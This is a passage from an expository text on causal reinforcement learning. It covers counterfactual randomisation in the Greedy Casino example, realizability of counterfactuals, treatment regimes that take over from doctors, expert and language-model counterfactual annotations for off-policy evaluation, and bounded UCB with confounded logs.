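The easiest check is to put the recorded action back into the model. The three steps should then return the recorded outcome. If the outcome changes, the model has not held the hidden causes fixed. Passing this check is only weak evidence that a model is correct, because both coin models pass.

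Testing on unused parts of the log is also weak. In the shop, a model in which profit is pure chance would predict another year of the manager's results as well as any model could. The test has to use actions that someone imposed. An engineer can choose a policy that wasn't used to fit the model, compute its counterfactual outcome for every logged case, and compare the average with the average outcome in a small trial of that policy. The earlier ten-day trial of matching orders to the stock level would show that the pure-chance model is wrong, because under that model six or more profitable days would occur in only about one in 6,800 such trials.

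The engineer should make this comparison state by state, as when checking a log against an experiment. The engineer should also train one agent with the generated data and one without it, then compare their rewards in the real environment. Values estimated by the model can't replace these rewards, because the model's errors affect its estimates too.

In a simulator, one can rerun an episode with the same random numbers and a different action. This gives the true counterfactual for the simulator, although the outcomes of the two actions may be related differently in the real world. With people, a trial that records the intended action tests the model more strictly than an ordinary trial, because the model has to match the results for each intention separately. In the first clinic, a model that ignored age could predict the correct overall recovery rate under treatment 0 and still miss how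 that rate differs between patients about to get treatment 1 and the rest.

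## Measuring counterfactual rewards by recording the intended action

A trial that records what people were about to do measures rewards of the form E[Y_x|x′] directly, so it can replace a model as well as test one. Knowing these rewards did not change the decision in the first clinic, because treatment 0 was at least as good for every patient. But in a casino example that researchers have used since 2015, the best choice always depends on these rewards.

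### The Greedy Casino

Forney and colleagues describe a casino with four slot machines, numbered 0 to 3. Which machine a gambler picks depends on whether the gambler is drunk (D = 1) and whether the machines are blinking (B = 1). Each is true half the time, and gamblers don't notice the effect of either. When free to choose, they play machine B + 2D. For example, a sober gambler plays machine 0 when the machines aren't blinking, and a drunk gambler plays machine 3 when they are.

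The owners know this, and their machines can detect drunkenness. The owners set the win rates below, where bold marks the machine the gambler would naturally play.

| Machine played | Sober, not blinking | Sober, blinking | Drunk, not blinking | Drunk, blinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **0.20** | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.60 | **0.20** | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.60 | **0.20** | 0.30 |
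| 3 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.60 | **0.20** |

Gamblers who follow their inclination always land on a bold number, so they win 20 per cent of the time. Gamblers who pick a machine at random win (0.20 + 0.30 + 0.50 + 0.60)/4 = 40 per cent of the time, whichever machine they get, because the four columns are equally likely. In each column, the 0.60 is on the machine after the one the gambler was about to play (machine 0 follows machine 3), so gamblers who move on by one machine win 60 per cent of the time.

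State law requires a win rate of at least 30 per cent. When gamblers complain, an inspector recruits some of them, assigns them to machines at random, finds a win rate of 40 per cent and concludes that the casino complies. That figure is correct for gamblers assigned at random, but gamblers normally choose their own machines.

The four machines look identical in both the log and the experiment, but comparing the two sources still helps a little. If a machine pays 0.20 to the quarter of gamblers who intended to play it and 0.40 on average, it must pay an average of (4 × 0.40 − 0.20)/3 = 0.467 to the rest. A gambler could therefore win 46.7 per cent of the time by noticing which machine they were about to play and picking one of the other three at random. Finding the machine that pays 0.60 requires measuring the payout rate for each combination of intended and played machine.

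### Recording the intention and then randomising

Counterfactual randomisation, the procedure described earlier for the clinic, can fill in those cells. Someone stops each gambler just before they play, records the machine x′ they intended to play, and draws the final machine x at random. The agent then stores the reward under both x′ and x.

Once the table is full enough, the agent keeps recording intentions but stops choosing actions at random. It takes the action x that maximises E[Y_x|x′], a rule that Forney and colleagues call the regret decision criterion.

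Bareinboim (2020), in *Towards Causal Reinforcement Learning (CRL)*, points out that this procedure differs only slightly from those that produce more familiar kinds of data. Letting the gambler play uninterrupted produces observational data. Interrupting the gambler and randomising the action produces experimental data, and recording the intended action before randomising makes the data counterfactual.

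The proof that this works is short. Let I be the intended action, R the random device and U the hidden causes, with R independent of U. The equations are

I = f(U), X = g(I, R), Y = h(X, U)

Now take the average reward in one cell of the table:

E[Y | I = x′, X = x] = E[h(x, U) | I = x′, X = x] = E[h(x, U) | I = x′] = E[Y_x|x′]

The first equality holds because X = x in all these cases. The second holds because, among people with the same intention, only the random device determines the final action, and the device is unrelated to U. The third holds because h(x, U) is the reward that x would bring, and the people with I = x′ are exactly those who would have done x′ if left alone. In a causal diagram, the only back-door path from the final action to the reward runs through the intended action, so conditioning on the intended action blocks that path.

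Like the gambler, the agent doesn't need to know what the hidden causes are. The proof also holds for any number of actions, whereas a log and a plain experiment determine every cell only when there are two actions.

Recording the intended action makes the table of reward estimates larger. With four machines and four possible intentions, it has 16 cells. Distinguishing a reward rate of 0.6 from one of 0.5, with 80 per cent power at the 5 per cent significance level, takes about 385 plays per cell, or about 6,200 in total if the agent spreads them evenly. An adaptive method needs fewer because it soon stops trying machines with low reward rates. Bareinboim and colleagues run a separate copy of UCB for each intended action. An agent can also fill some cells from existing logs and trials.

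### Why ordinary bandit algorithms stay at 40 per cent

A standard bandit algorithm picks a machine using earlier results. Those results don't show whether the current gambler is drunk or the machines are blinking now, so the expected reward is 0.40 whichever machine it picks. Over 1,000 rounds it wins about 400 times, while an agent that already knows the rule of moving on by one wins about 600. More rounds won't help, because the four machines have the same average reward. Forney and colleagues ran several standard algorithms in the casino, including UCB and Thompson sampling, and all of them only matched the inspector's random assignment.

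Bareinboim and colleagues give the example of a casino with two machines, where gamblers win 15 per cent of the time if they follow their inclination, 30 per cent if they choose at random and 45 per cent if they always do the opposite of what they're inclined to do. In their simulations of 1,000 rounds, the regret of ordinary UCB grew steadily, while the version that took intentions into account learned to pick the better machine.

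They also state that in some environments an algorithm that ignores intentions must lose at least 0.5 per round. They give the casino as an example, but the loss there is only 0.45 − 0.30 = 0.15. A simpler game does reach 0.5. In this game, a hidden fair coin decides which of two actions a person leans towards, and only the other action pays. A player who ignores the intention wins half the time, while one who goes against it always wins.

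### Is this just a contextual bandit?

Bareinboim and colleagues address the objection that their method only adds the intended action as another context in a contextual bandit. They reply that a context is the same whether the agent observes or intervenes, whereas the intended action exists only when people act naturally and disappears under do(x). They add that ordinary online algorithms discard the intended action.

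The claim about disappearing is hard to reconcile with Forney and colleagues' own procedure, which records the intention in every round, even when the final action differs. In the proof above, I behaves exactly like a context, and they write that their criterion is "equivalently an interventional quantity". The objection is therefore right as a point about algorithms, since any competent contextual bandit would find the 60 per cent policy if its data included the intended machine.

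The counterfactual reading still helps in deciding what data to record and how to use it. An engineer listing possible contexts would think of the patient's blood pressure or the time of day, but probably not of an intended action that nobody will carry out. The reading also makes it possible to use data collected without a column for intentions. In an undisturbed log, people do what they intended, so the log fills every cell of the table where the intended and final actions match. A log that omitted a context such as the weather could not fill any single cell. The reading also reveals a problem for automation, because the intended action is no longer available as a context once the person who supplies it is gone.

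### How the record can fail

Gamblers must report the machine they actually intend to play. Suppose half of them name a machine at random instead. Every cell then moves halfway towards 0.40, so the best cells fall from 0.60 to 0.50 and the cells where intended and final machines match rise from 0.20 to 0.30. That rise is a sign of careless answers, because the matching cells should equal the win rates in an undisturbed log. Careless answers reduce the reward, but the table still correctly describes what each final action brings to people who give each answer. The policy will therefore win the predicted 50 per cent of the time if people go on answering in the same way.

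Gamblers may stop reporting their intended machine truthfully, especially once they know the rule. A gambler who wants machine 3, and has learned that the system moves everyone on by one, can report machine 2. If everyone does this, they all get the machine they wanted and the win rate drops from 60 to 20 per cent. The reports would look normal, with a quarter naming each machine, so the problem would show up only in the rewards. Continuing to randomise in a few of the rounds after launch would show which cells had changed.

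Asking people what they intend to do must also leave their intention unchanged. People may change their minds several times before acting, and Bareinboim and colleagues treat only the last choice as the intention, so a question asked too early may record a choice that later changes. The question can also prompt further thought. One sign of this is that the shares of intended actions differ from the shares of actions in an undisturbed log. A better test is to randomly assign people either to act without interruption or to state their intention and then carry it out. If the two groups' choices or rewards differ by more than chance would explain, the question has changed something. It could even change the hidden cause, for example if a gambler sobers up while answering and then gets the payouts for sober gamblers.

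Finally, the intention must carry information about the hidden cause. If it doesn't, a given final action earns the same reward whatever the person intended, and the agent gains nothing by splitting its data by intention. A sign of this is that a policy that uses intentions earns no more than one that ignores them, although this also happens in the first clinic, where the intention is informative but never changes the best choice.

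Bareinboim concludes that if E[Y_x|x′] equals E[Y|do(x)] for every x and x′, a system can replace the human expert without losing reward. The two are equal whenever the learner sees everything relevant that the expert used. For the same reason, recording a program's intended actions adds nothing if all its inputs are logged, but it could help if the program is an older controller with a sensor that the new agent lacks.

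### Which counterfactuals an experiment can sample

Recording a person's intended action before they act lets an experiment measure counterfactual rewards. Experiments were usually thought unable to reach counterfactuals, the third level of Pearl's hierarchy. Shpitser and Pearl argued that an observation and an action can contradict each other, so no experiment could reproduce both. When the intended action is recorded first, the observation is about what the person was going to do, so it doesn't contradict what they then do.

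Raghavan and Bareinboim (2025), in *Counterfactual Realizability*, worked out which counterfactual distributions are realizable. A distribution is realizable if some sequence of physical steps can draw a sample from it, with all its variables measured on the same unit, such as one patient or one round at a slot machine. A quantity can be realizable without being identifiable from logs and ordinary trials, as with the casino's individual cells.

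Their physical assumption is that a unit can go through each causal mechanism only once. A patient who has reacted to one drug can take another later, but may have developed a tolerance and so counts as a new unit. They give an algorithm that decides whether any given distribution is realizable, and prove that it identifies every realizable one. If the experimenter can set the inputs to each mechanism separately, a quantity is realizable unless it depends on the same variable under two different sets of conditions.

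| Quantity | What one unit would have to supply | Realizable? |
|---|---|---|
| Reward of x among people who intended x′ | one intention, one reward | yes |
| One patient's outcomes under both treatments | two outcomes | no |
| Chance that a patient who failed on treatment 1 would have recovered on treatment 0 | two outcomes | no |
| Chance of a speeding ticket for a car that looks red but drove as a blue car | one drive, one ticket decision | yes |

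The last row comes from Raghavan and Bareinboim's example of an automated speed camera. Auditors suspect that the software penalises red cars. To test this, they let a blue car drive past and recolour it red in the video before the software processes it. If the software tickets 10 per cent of blue cars and 13 per cent of the same cars recoloured red, the difference of 3 percentage points is the direct effect of colour, with the driving held fixed. Giving drivers cars of random colours wouldn't isolate this effect, because colour can also affect how people drive, for instance through the reactions of others on the road.

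The video edit and the casino procedure both change a value as one later mechanism receives it, without erasing the original. This requires a point where someone can intervene, such as the pause before a gambler pulls the lever. If a drug affects the heart and the kidneys only through blood pressure, no experiment can combine the heart's response to the drug with the kidneys' response to a placebo in one patient, because the patient's blood pressure would need to have two values at once.

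The assumption that each mechanism runs only once is more realistic for patients than for software. If the ticket program is deterministic, the auditors can run it on both versions of one video and see both decisions. For people, the joint outcomes cannot be determined without an untestable assumption like those behind the Gumbel-max model. *Optimal Experiments for Partial Causal Effect Identification* (2026) notes that assuming a treatment harms nobody can narrow the bounds on such quantities.

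### Sequences of decisions

In a Markov decision process, the agent can treat the state and the intended action together as one larger state. Bareinboim and colleagues show that the usual value recursion then works:

Q(s,x′,x) = R(s,x′,x) + γ Σ P(s₂,x₂′|s,x′,x) max Q(s₂,x₂′,x₂)

Here x′ is the intended action, x is the final action, and the subscript 2 marks the next step. The sum runs over next states and next intended actions, and the maximum is over the next final action. The recursion assumes that the hidden causes are drawn afresh at every step. If a patient's frailty persists, last month's intended action still carries information about it that the enlarged state leaves out.

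In the shop, the manager's intended order is X′ = S ⊕ D, so anyone who knows the stock level and the intention can work out whether there is a disturbance. Doing the opposite of what the manager intends gives Y = 1 ⊕ F, a profit on 90 per cent of days. The best rule based on stock alone, "action equals state", makes a profit on 82 per cent of days. A learning algorithm that ignores the manager's intention therefore earns at least 0.08 a day less than doing the opposite of that intention, however long it runs.

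Poor performance alone is no reason to exclude a person from the decision process. The manager makes a profit on only 10 per cent of days when left in charge, but is responding to something the machine can't observe, and the manager's errors are regular enough for the machine to correct.

### How often to ask

Using intentions requires keeping a person available, which costs money and takes up that person's attention. Bareinboim and colleagues treat this as a trade-off between autonomy and reward, and limit the share of time in which the system may use human input. For example, a self-driving car might consult its driver for at most 10 per cent of a journey. At each step, the policy uses the state to determine whether to request input. If it does, it may use the input to choose an action; otherwise it must use the state alone.

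In the shop, each question adds 0.08 to the expected profit at every stock level, and the results follow from this figure. The totals use a discount factor of 0.9.

| Share of days on which the machine asks | Profit per day | Total discounted profit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.820 | 8.20 |
| 10% | 0.828 | 8.28 |
| 50% | 0.860 | 8.60 |
| 90% | 0.892 | 8.92 |
| 100% | 0.900 | 9.00 |

Asking is worthwhile if a question costs less than 0.08 of a profitable day. When the benefit of asking varies between states, it matters which days the machine asks. If the disturbance were certain to occur whenever the shelf was full, the machine could choose the right action on those days without asking, and ask only when the shelf was empty. Finding the best policy under a question budget is harder than ordinary planning, because the policy can't depend on the intention when the machine hasn't asked. This constraint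 turns a linear optimisation problem into a non-convex one.

The machine still needs the person after it has finished learning. A disturbance may or may not be present on a given day, and even with a perfect model of the shop, the machine can't determine whether there is one today.

### Doctors and treatment algorithms

Statisticians have developed the same idea for medicine. In 2024, Stensrud and colleagues studied treatment rules that use the "natural treatment value", the treatment a patient would get if no rule assigned one. They called the best such rules "superoptimal" because these rules do at least as well as both the doctors and the rule usually called optimal, which uses only recorded facts about the patient.

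Laurendeau, Sarvet and Stensrud (2026) study treatments with several decisions in *Optimal sequential decision-making with initiation regimes*. Recording intentions is much harder in this setting. Once an algorithm is making the decisions, doctors have little reason to work out what they would have done, and their answers may become less reliable after the algorithm has contradicted them a few times.

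Their solution is to use the doctor's intentions only while the doctor is still acting on them. Under an "initiation regime", the doctor treats the patient as usual until the algorithm estimates that it can do better, and the algorithm makes every decision from then on. The time of the switch can differ between patients. Early on, a doctor may notice frailty or subtle symptoms that are never recorded. Later, the records contain the patient's response and side effects, so the algorithm has more information.

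The best regime of this kind does at least as well as the doctors alone or the algorithm alone, because the options include never switching and switching immediately. This holds only for the true best regime, and one estimated from a small study could still switch at a bad time. A rule that used reliable intentions at every step would do at least as well as the best switching regime, but someone would have to keep collecting those intentions.

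When there are two treatments and one decision, an ordinary trial and a log from the same population are enough to find the superoptimal rule, using the equation that gave 0.5 in the first clinic. They are not enough when there are more decisions, because estimating the effect of switching midway requires patients whose doctor chose the first treatment and whose second treatment was random. Neither dataset includes such patients, since doctors chose every treatment in the log and every treatment was randomized in the trial.

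Laurendeau and colleagues therefore propose a trial that patients enter at different times. At each decision, chance determines whether a patient stays with the doctor or moves into the randomised part for good. With two decisions, two treatments and no other recorded facts, this makes seven arms:

- one in which the doctor makes both decisions;
- two in which the doctor makes the first decision and chance the second;
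- four in which chance makes both.

An ordinary sequential trial has only the last four.

The case study concerns a trial that randomly assigned 630 people with chronic lower back pain to either the drug duloxetine or a self-care programme, and three months later to either exercise and manual therapy or a form of psychotherapy. The trial did not record what the patients' doctors would have recommended, so its data can identify the best conventional treatment rule but not the best moment to take over from a doctor.

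Some existing practice resembles an initiation regime. In a 1998 trial of blood-thinning drugs that Laurendeau and colleagues cite, doctors set the doses for 79 per cent of the computer group during the first three weeks, until the program had enough history for the clinicians to trust it. The computer group then stayed closer to the target for blood clotting than the group under ordinary care. But doctors alone treated the ordinary-care group, so the comparison can't show whether the doctors' decisions in those first three weeks helped. Laurendeau and colleagues know of no sequential trial that has recorded the intended treatment at every step.

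## Asking experts what an untried action would have done

When logged data exist but experiments are not allowed, an expert can sometimes judge what another action would have done. A clinician who reads that a patient received 20 milliequivalents of intravenous potassium can estimate what the patient's blood potassium would have been after 40. Such an estimate is called a counterfactual annotation. Experts' time is expensive and their answers can be wrong, so it matters which cases they judge and how an estimator uses their answers.

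### Choosing the cases to ask about

In active learning, a program chooses the examples that people label for it. Sundin, Schulam and colleagues (2019), in *Active Learning for Decision-Making from Imbalanced Observational Data*, apply this to untried actions. A doctor must choose between two treatments for a new patient, and a model trained on a log predicts the outcome of each. Sundin and colleagues want to reduce the Type S error (S for "sign"), which is the probability that the model prefers the wrong treatment. If the predicted difference between the treatments has a bell-shaped distribution, the estimated error is

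Φ(−|mean difference| / standard deviation of the difference)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A predicted advantage of 5 points with a standard deviation of 10 gives an error of 0.31. If more data cut the standard deviation to 5, the error would fall to 0.16.

An obvious plan is to ask about the past patients whose outcomes are hardest to predict. Sundin and colleagues instead look for the question that should most reduce the error for the new patient:

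1. Take a past patient and the treatment that patient did not get.
2. List the answers an expert might give, with the probability the model assigns to each.
3. Refit the model to each possible answer and recalculate the error for the new patient.
4. Average these errors, repeat for the other past patients, and ask the question with the lowest average.

Suppose the model recommends treatment A for the new patient, with a 0.3 chance of being wrong. An expert could be asked about a similar past patient. With probability 0.6, the answer would support A and cut the chance of error to 0.1. Otherwise the model would recommend treatment B, with a 0.4 chance of error. The average chance of error after asking is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.22. A question about a very different patient might leave it at 0.3, even if that patient's outcome is very uncertain.

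One test used logs of 30 simulated patients, and another used the real characteristics of 747 infants with computer-generated outcomes. A single answer significantly raised the share of correct decisions for the infants, and for two of the three groups of simulated patients. A standard method that seeks information about the whole population still did slightly worse on the simulated patients after five answers.

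Asking which treatment would have been better was more effective than asking what the outcome would have been. But the simulated expert had an advantage on the first question because it compared the true probabilities, whereas its answer about an outcome was a single random yes or no.

The experts in these tests were programs that gave the true answer plus random noise. The method also assumes that the log records every factor that influenced both the doctors' choices and the outcome, so it can fill gaps in such a log but does not correct for confounding. *ActiveCQ* (2025) covers a more limited case, in which the learner can request only the outcome of the action taken.

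### Adding the answers to an estimate

Adding the experts' answers to the log as extra entries can bias an estimate even when every answer is correct. Tang and Wiens (2023) show this in *Counterfactual-Augmented Importance Sampling for Semi-Offline Policy Evaluation* with an example of two states and two actions, which can be recast as a clinic with two drugs. Half of the patients have mild cases and always recover, and the other half have severe cases and never do, whichever drug they get. The doctors gave everyone drug A. An expert correctly judges that each mild patient would also have recovered on drug B, but gives no answers about the severe patients.

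The new policy gives drug B to mild patients and drug A to severe ones, so its true recovery rate is 0.5. With 100 patients of each kind, adding the experts' 100 answers makes a log of 300 entries, 200 of them mild. Half of the mild entries show drug B, so importance weighting gives each a weight of 2. The estimate is 200/300 = 0.67, because the extra entries make mild cases look twice as common as severe ones.

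Tang and Wiens avoid this by giving each patient a total weight of 1, which they split between the recorded reward and the answers. One patient's contribution is

w(x) × π(x|s)/b⁺(x|s) × y + Σ w(x′) × π(x′|s)/b⁺(x′|s) × g(x′)

Here x is the recorded action, y is its reward, and g(x′) is the expert's answer for an untried action x′. The weights w add up to 1, π is the new policy, and b⁺(x|s) is the average weight that action x receives among patients in state s.

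In the example, each mild patient's weight is split equally between the drugs, so b⁺ is 0.5 for both. The term for drug A is 0 because the new policy never gives it to mild patients. The term for drug B is 0.5 × 1/0.5 × 1 = 1. Severe patients contribute 0, so the average over all 200 patients is 0.5, which is the correct value.

If experts answer for every untried action and the weights are equal, the formula reduces to

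π(x|s) y + Σ π(x′|s) g(x′)

The behaviour policy no longer appears in the estimator, so nobody needs to estimate it. But the experts' systematic errors still bias the result. If doctors gave a treatment to 20 per cent of patients, experts supply the other 80 per cent of the evidence about it. If they overrate the treatment by 0.1, the estimated value of always giving it is 0.08 too high.

The expert's task is harder when decisions come in a sequence, because the answer must cover everything that would happen after the untried action if all later choices followed the new policy. A clinician is more likely to imagine the usual care continuing. Tang and Wiens compared both kinds of answer in the sepsis simulator, using 50 logs of 1,000 episodes each, with rewards between −1 and 1.

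| Method | Typical error (root mean square) | Rank correlation with the policies' true values |
|---|---|---|
| Log alone | 0.113 | 0.60 |
| Answers added as log entries | 0.128 | 0.09 |
| Weighted, answers assume the new policy | 0.013 | 0.995 |
| Weighted, answers assume usual care | 0.070 | 0.96 |
| Same, corrected with a model of the log | 0.028 | 0.98 |

Using experts' answers in the wrong place was worse than using no answers, even when the answers were perfect. The correction in the last row estimates how much each answer would change if later actions followed the new policy.

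The simulator supplied an answer for every untried treatment at every step. To match this for 1,000 patients, each with 20 decisions among eight treatments, experts would have to give 140,000 answers. Tang and Wiens suggest fitting a model to the answers experts do give and using it to fill in the rest, which also helped in the simulator.

### Limiting the damage from wrong answers

A doubly robust estimator predicts the reward of the new policy and then corrects the prediction with the log. One record contributes

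R̂(s,π) + π(x|s)/b(x|s) × [y − R̂(s,x)]

where R̂(s,x) is the predicted reward of an action and R̂(s,π) is its average under the new policy. Mandyam, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *CANDOR*, compared three ways of adding expert answers: in the prediction, in the correction, or in both. Only the first keeps the estimate unbiased when the answers are biased.

Suppose experts overrate a treatment that doctors gave to half of the patients, so the model predicts a rate of 0.7 when the true rate is 0.5. Each treated patient's record has a weight of 2, so the average correction is 0.5 × 2 × (0.5 − 0.7) = −0.2, which brings the estimate back to 0.5. The experts' errors make the estimate noisier but don't shift it on average.

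This guarantee requires known probabilities for the behaviour policy and a log that includes every action the new policy might take. An expert's opinion would be most valuable for a drug that no doctor has prescribed, but the guarantee doesn't cover that case because no record can correct the prediction.

In simulations, Mandyam and colleagues found that systematic errors in the answers harmed the estimates far more than random ones did. They also tested the estimators on hospital records of potassium treatment, with 100 answers from OpenAI's o1 model. Using the answers only in the prediction gave the lowest error, and the weighted estimator of Tang and Wiens gave the highest.

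### Answers from language models

Language models make it affordable to collect hundreds of answers. *APRIL* (Mandyam, Limaye and colleagues, 2025) gave five models a patient's record and a passage from a medical reference work, and asked them to predict the patient's blood potassium or sodium level after a different dose. A fixed formula turned each predicted level into a reward, which was 1 within the normal range and decreased as the level moved further outside it.

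The benefit depended on how much the new policy differed from the one that produced the log. When the log covered patients on low doses and the new policy gave high doses, the answers cut the error by up to 83 per cent for potassium and 49 per cent for sodium. There was little error to remove when the two policies were almost the same. The gains levelled off after about 700 answers for potassium and 500 for sodium. Averaging two models' answers was no better than using the best single model's.

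These results are encouraging for a simple outcome with a well-understood response to treatment. They are less conclusive about policies in general, because the "true" value of each new policy was the average reward of a different group of patients, and differences between the patients could account for some of the measured error.

More answers can also make an estimate worse. Xiang, Eshragh and colleagues (2026), in *Budgeted Multi-Source Counterfactual Annotation for Off-Policy Evaluation*, study which answers to buy when they enter only the prediction. For one action in one state, considered separately, a first answer does no harm if

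ε² ≤ (1 − b(x|s)) × [(n + 1)σ²/n − Δ]

Here ε is the source's systematic error, n is the number of recorded rewards for that action, σ² is the variance of those rewards, and Δ is the extra variance of the answers. Suppose ten recorded patients received a treatment with a recovery rate of one half, doctors give it 20 per cent of the time, and the answers are no noisier than real outcomes. A first answer helps even if the source is off by as much as 0.47. But if the source is off by 0.3, one answer is best, and three answers would make the estimate less precise than none.

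Xiang and colleagues tested their purchasing method with three language models and data from an online tutoring system. It cut the mean squared error by 10.8 per cent when they treated each model's bias and noise as known. Repeatedly buying the answer with the largest gain per unit of cost cut the error by 10.6 per cent. The purchasing method's reduction was 8.5 per cent when they estimated bias and noise from a pilot, which used 20 answers from each model and 20 real rewards for every combination of state and action. A hospital that has never tried an action has no such rewards for it, so it cannot measure a source's bias this way.

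### Experts who learned from the same cases

Human experts have seen more than the log contains, but their experience may come from the same confounded decisions. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies 2,497 patients who reached hospital after a cardiac arrest. Nobody could observe whether 1,429 of them would have recovered with continued treatment, because doctors withdrew life support or another emergency, such as organ failure, intervened. Three to five clinicians judged each of these patients' chances of waking and leaving hospital alive if life support had continued.

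Doctors have long worried that such predictions can be self-fulfilling. If they believe that patients with a certain sign never wake, they withdraw life support, the patients die, and the belief appears correct. Clinicians trained on such cases could all make the same mistake, so Shen and colleagues do not treat the clinicians' answers as the truth. They add that disagreement between clinicians may reflect real uncertainty about the outcome, not just noise.

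They also found that models with similar accuracy on patients with known outcomes could give quite different probabilities for patients whose outcomes were unknown. Bringing their own model closer to the clinicians' answers generally made it less accurate on the known outcomes. The clinicians might be wrong, or the two groups of patients might differ in ways the model doesn't capture, and it isn't possible to tell from the data which explanation is right.

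In the first clinic's log, no patient who received treatment 0 recovered, although the treatment would cure 40 per cent of all patients. Suppose experts judge how the 80 patients in every 100 who received treatment 1 would have done on treatment 0. Experts who know the patients' ages and how the drugs work would say that 40 of these 80 would have recovered, while experts who learned from the clinic's results would say that none would have.

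| Estimated recovery rate under treatment 0 | Experts who know ages and drugs | Experts who learned from the log |
|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight estimator | 0.4 | 0 |
| Doubly robust estimator | 0 | 0 |

The doubly robust estimator fails even with perfect experts. Their answers raise its prediction to 0.4, but each of the log's 20 failures has a weight of 5, so the correction subtracts the full 0.4. This estimator corrects the experts' errors when the log is sound, whereas the equal-weight estimator can use good experts' answers to offset a bad log. An engineer has to decide whether the log or the experts are more trustworthy before choosing an estimator.

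### Checking the answers

Repeating questions is the easiest check. Asking an expert about the same case twice, some weeks apart, measures that person's consistency, and asking several experts measures how much they differ. Neither reveals an error they all share. If each expert's individual error has a standard deviation of 0.2, averaging five experts reduces it to 0.09, but a shared error of 0.15 stays at 0.15. Including experts from hospitals with different treatment habits is more informative. If their answers differ systematically from those of the local experts, at least one group's experience is misleading or does not transfer.

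For language models, the wording should change too. *Counterfactual Analysis via Large Language Models* (Yang, 2024) asked GPT-3.5, which is now long out of date, whether borrowers would default. The model predicted defaults on 1.7 per cent of loans when told to answer as the borrower, and on 36.1 per cent when told to answer as a credit expert with the same information. The actual rate was 12.3 per cent.

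A second check is to mix in cases with known outcomes. The engineer hides the outcome and asks the expert what the recorded action would have led to. The expert must not already know the outcome, and *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) warns that a language model's training data may include it. Using private records, or records created after the model's training cutoff, reduces that risk.

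Failing this check is a good reason to reject a source, but Yang rightly calls passing it necessary but not sufficient. In the first clinic, the experts who learned from the log would pass perfectly, because they know how patients did on the treatments those patients received. They would still miss the 40 recoveries in every 100 patients that treatment 0 would have brought. Similarly, in the potassium tests by Mandyam and colleagues, the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet predicted the known levels best, but o1's answers led to the best policy estimates.

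Only outcomes of the untried action can directly expose an error that the experts share. Even when testing a whole policy is banned, a trial on a few low-risk patients may be allowed, and the experts can write down their predictions before it starts. In the first clinic, a single recovery under treatment 0 would refute experts who predicted none. Comparing predictions with outcomes group by group matters here too, because *Can Language Models Boost the Power of Randomized Experiments Without Statistical Bias?* (2025) notes that the accuracy of language models' predictions can vary greatly between individuals.

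No one could ethically withdraw life support at random. But hospitals differ in how readily they withdraw it, so researchers could compare the experts' answers with what happened to similar patients at hospitals that continued treatment longer. This works only if the patients really are similar, including in ways the doctors saw at the bedside but did not record.

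## Using confounded logs to shorten online learning

An agent that can experiment usually also has a log, and a good log could spare it many early trials. In offline-to-online learning, the agent learns first from existing records and then from its own actions. A hidden confounder makes this risky because errors from the log can distort the agent's choices for a very long time.

### What goes wrong when the agent pools its data

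The simplest method treats every logged case as if the agent had chosen the action itself. In a version of the first clinic with a smaller gap between the drugs, treatment 0 still cures patients with U below 0.4, but treatment 1 now cures those with U below 0.3, so the recovery rates under imposed treatment are 0.4 and 0.3. In a log of 5,000 patients, 4,000 received treatment 1, and 1,500 of them recovered, a rate of 0.375. The other 1,000 received treatment 0, and none recovered.

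The agent adds its own results to these. After n trials of treatment 0, the pooled average for that treatment is 0.4n/(1,000 + n), which reaches 0.375 only at n = 15,000. The average for treatment 1 falls towards 0.3 as the agent tries it, but the average for treatment 0 would take 3,000 trials to reach even that level.

An agent that explores with UCB won't run those trials. UCB's bonus for an action shrinks with the number of cases on record, including the 1,000 logged failures of treatment 0. After the agent gives treatment 1 to 10,000 patients in a row, its score for treatment 1 is still about 0.36, compared with 0.14 for treatment 0. It would first try treatment 0 after more than 10¹⁹ patients. With a log of only 500 cases, it would do so after about 2,000. Pooling more of a confounded log therefore does more harm.

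Bareinboim and colleagues simulated this clinic with 5,000 logged cases and 10,000 rounds of learning. The pooled estimates favoured treatment 1 throughout the run. A UCB agent that ignored the log soon had accurate estimates and found the better drug.

Pooling logged data with online data works well when no hidden variable affects both action and reward. An agent with a long log then needs only a few online rounds.

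### Clipping the scores to what the log allows

A safer method uses the log only to limit what each action could be worth. Bareinboim and colleagues combine UCB with the natural bounds, which hold however strong the confounder is:

1. Calculate the natural bounds for each action from the log.
2. Before each round, calculate the usual UCB scores from the agent's own trials only.
3. If a score is above the action's upper bound, reduce it to that bound. If it is below the lower bound, raise it to that bound.
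4. Take the action with the highest clipped score, record the reward and return to step 2.

When the outcome is either recovery or no recovery, the upper bound is one minus the share of all logged patients who received the action and did not recover. In the original clinic, where the drugs' recovery rates differ by 0.3, 70 per cent of patients received treatment 1 and did not recover, so its score can't exceed 0.3. The score of treatment 0 almost always stays above its true rate of 0.4, so the agent almost never chooses treatment 1.

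In the clinic where the gap is 0.1, only half of the patients received treatment 1 and did not recover, so the cap is 0.5. Because this cap is above 0.4, the agent has to find out by experiment that treatment 1 is worse. The table shows the approximate expected number of recoveries lost over 10,000 patients, assuming that each treatment's average in the agent's own trials equals its true rate.

| Use of the 5,000 logged cases | Gap of 0.3 | Gap of 0.1 |
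|---|---|---|
| Pool them with the agent's trials | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| Ignore them | 47 | 88 |
| Clip scores to the natural bounds | about 0 | 88 |

In the simulations by Bareinboim and colleagues, too, clipping led to the better drug almost immediately when the gap was 0.3, but made virtually no difference when it was 0.1. Pooling did worst in both cases.

The cap of 0.5 postpones some losses. The agent gives treatment 0 to roughly the first 1,450 patients, because that treatment's score stays above 0.5 until then. It then makes up the missing trials of treatment 1 within about 400 patients. A clinic that expected to treat only 1,000 patients would therefore benefit from the cap, even though the total loss is the same in the long run.

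The proven regret limit for this method is the same as for plain UCB, 8 Σ ln(T)/Δ_x + (1 + π²/3) Σ Δ_x, except that the first sum includes only inferior actions whose upper bound is at least as high as the best action's expected reward. With two actions and a gap of 0.3, the first sum is empty, so the expected loss is at most 4.29 × 0.3 = 1.29 recoveries, however many patients the clinic treats. With a gap of 0.1, the limit is the same as for plain UCB.

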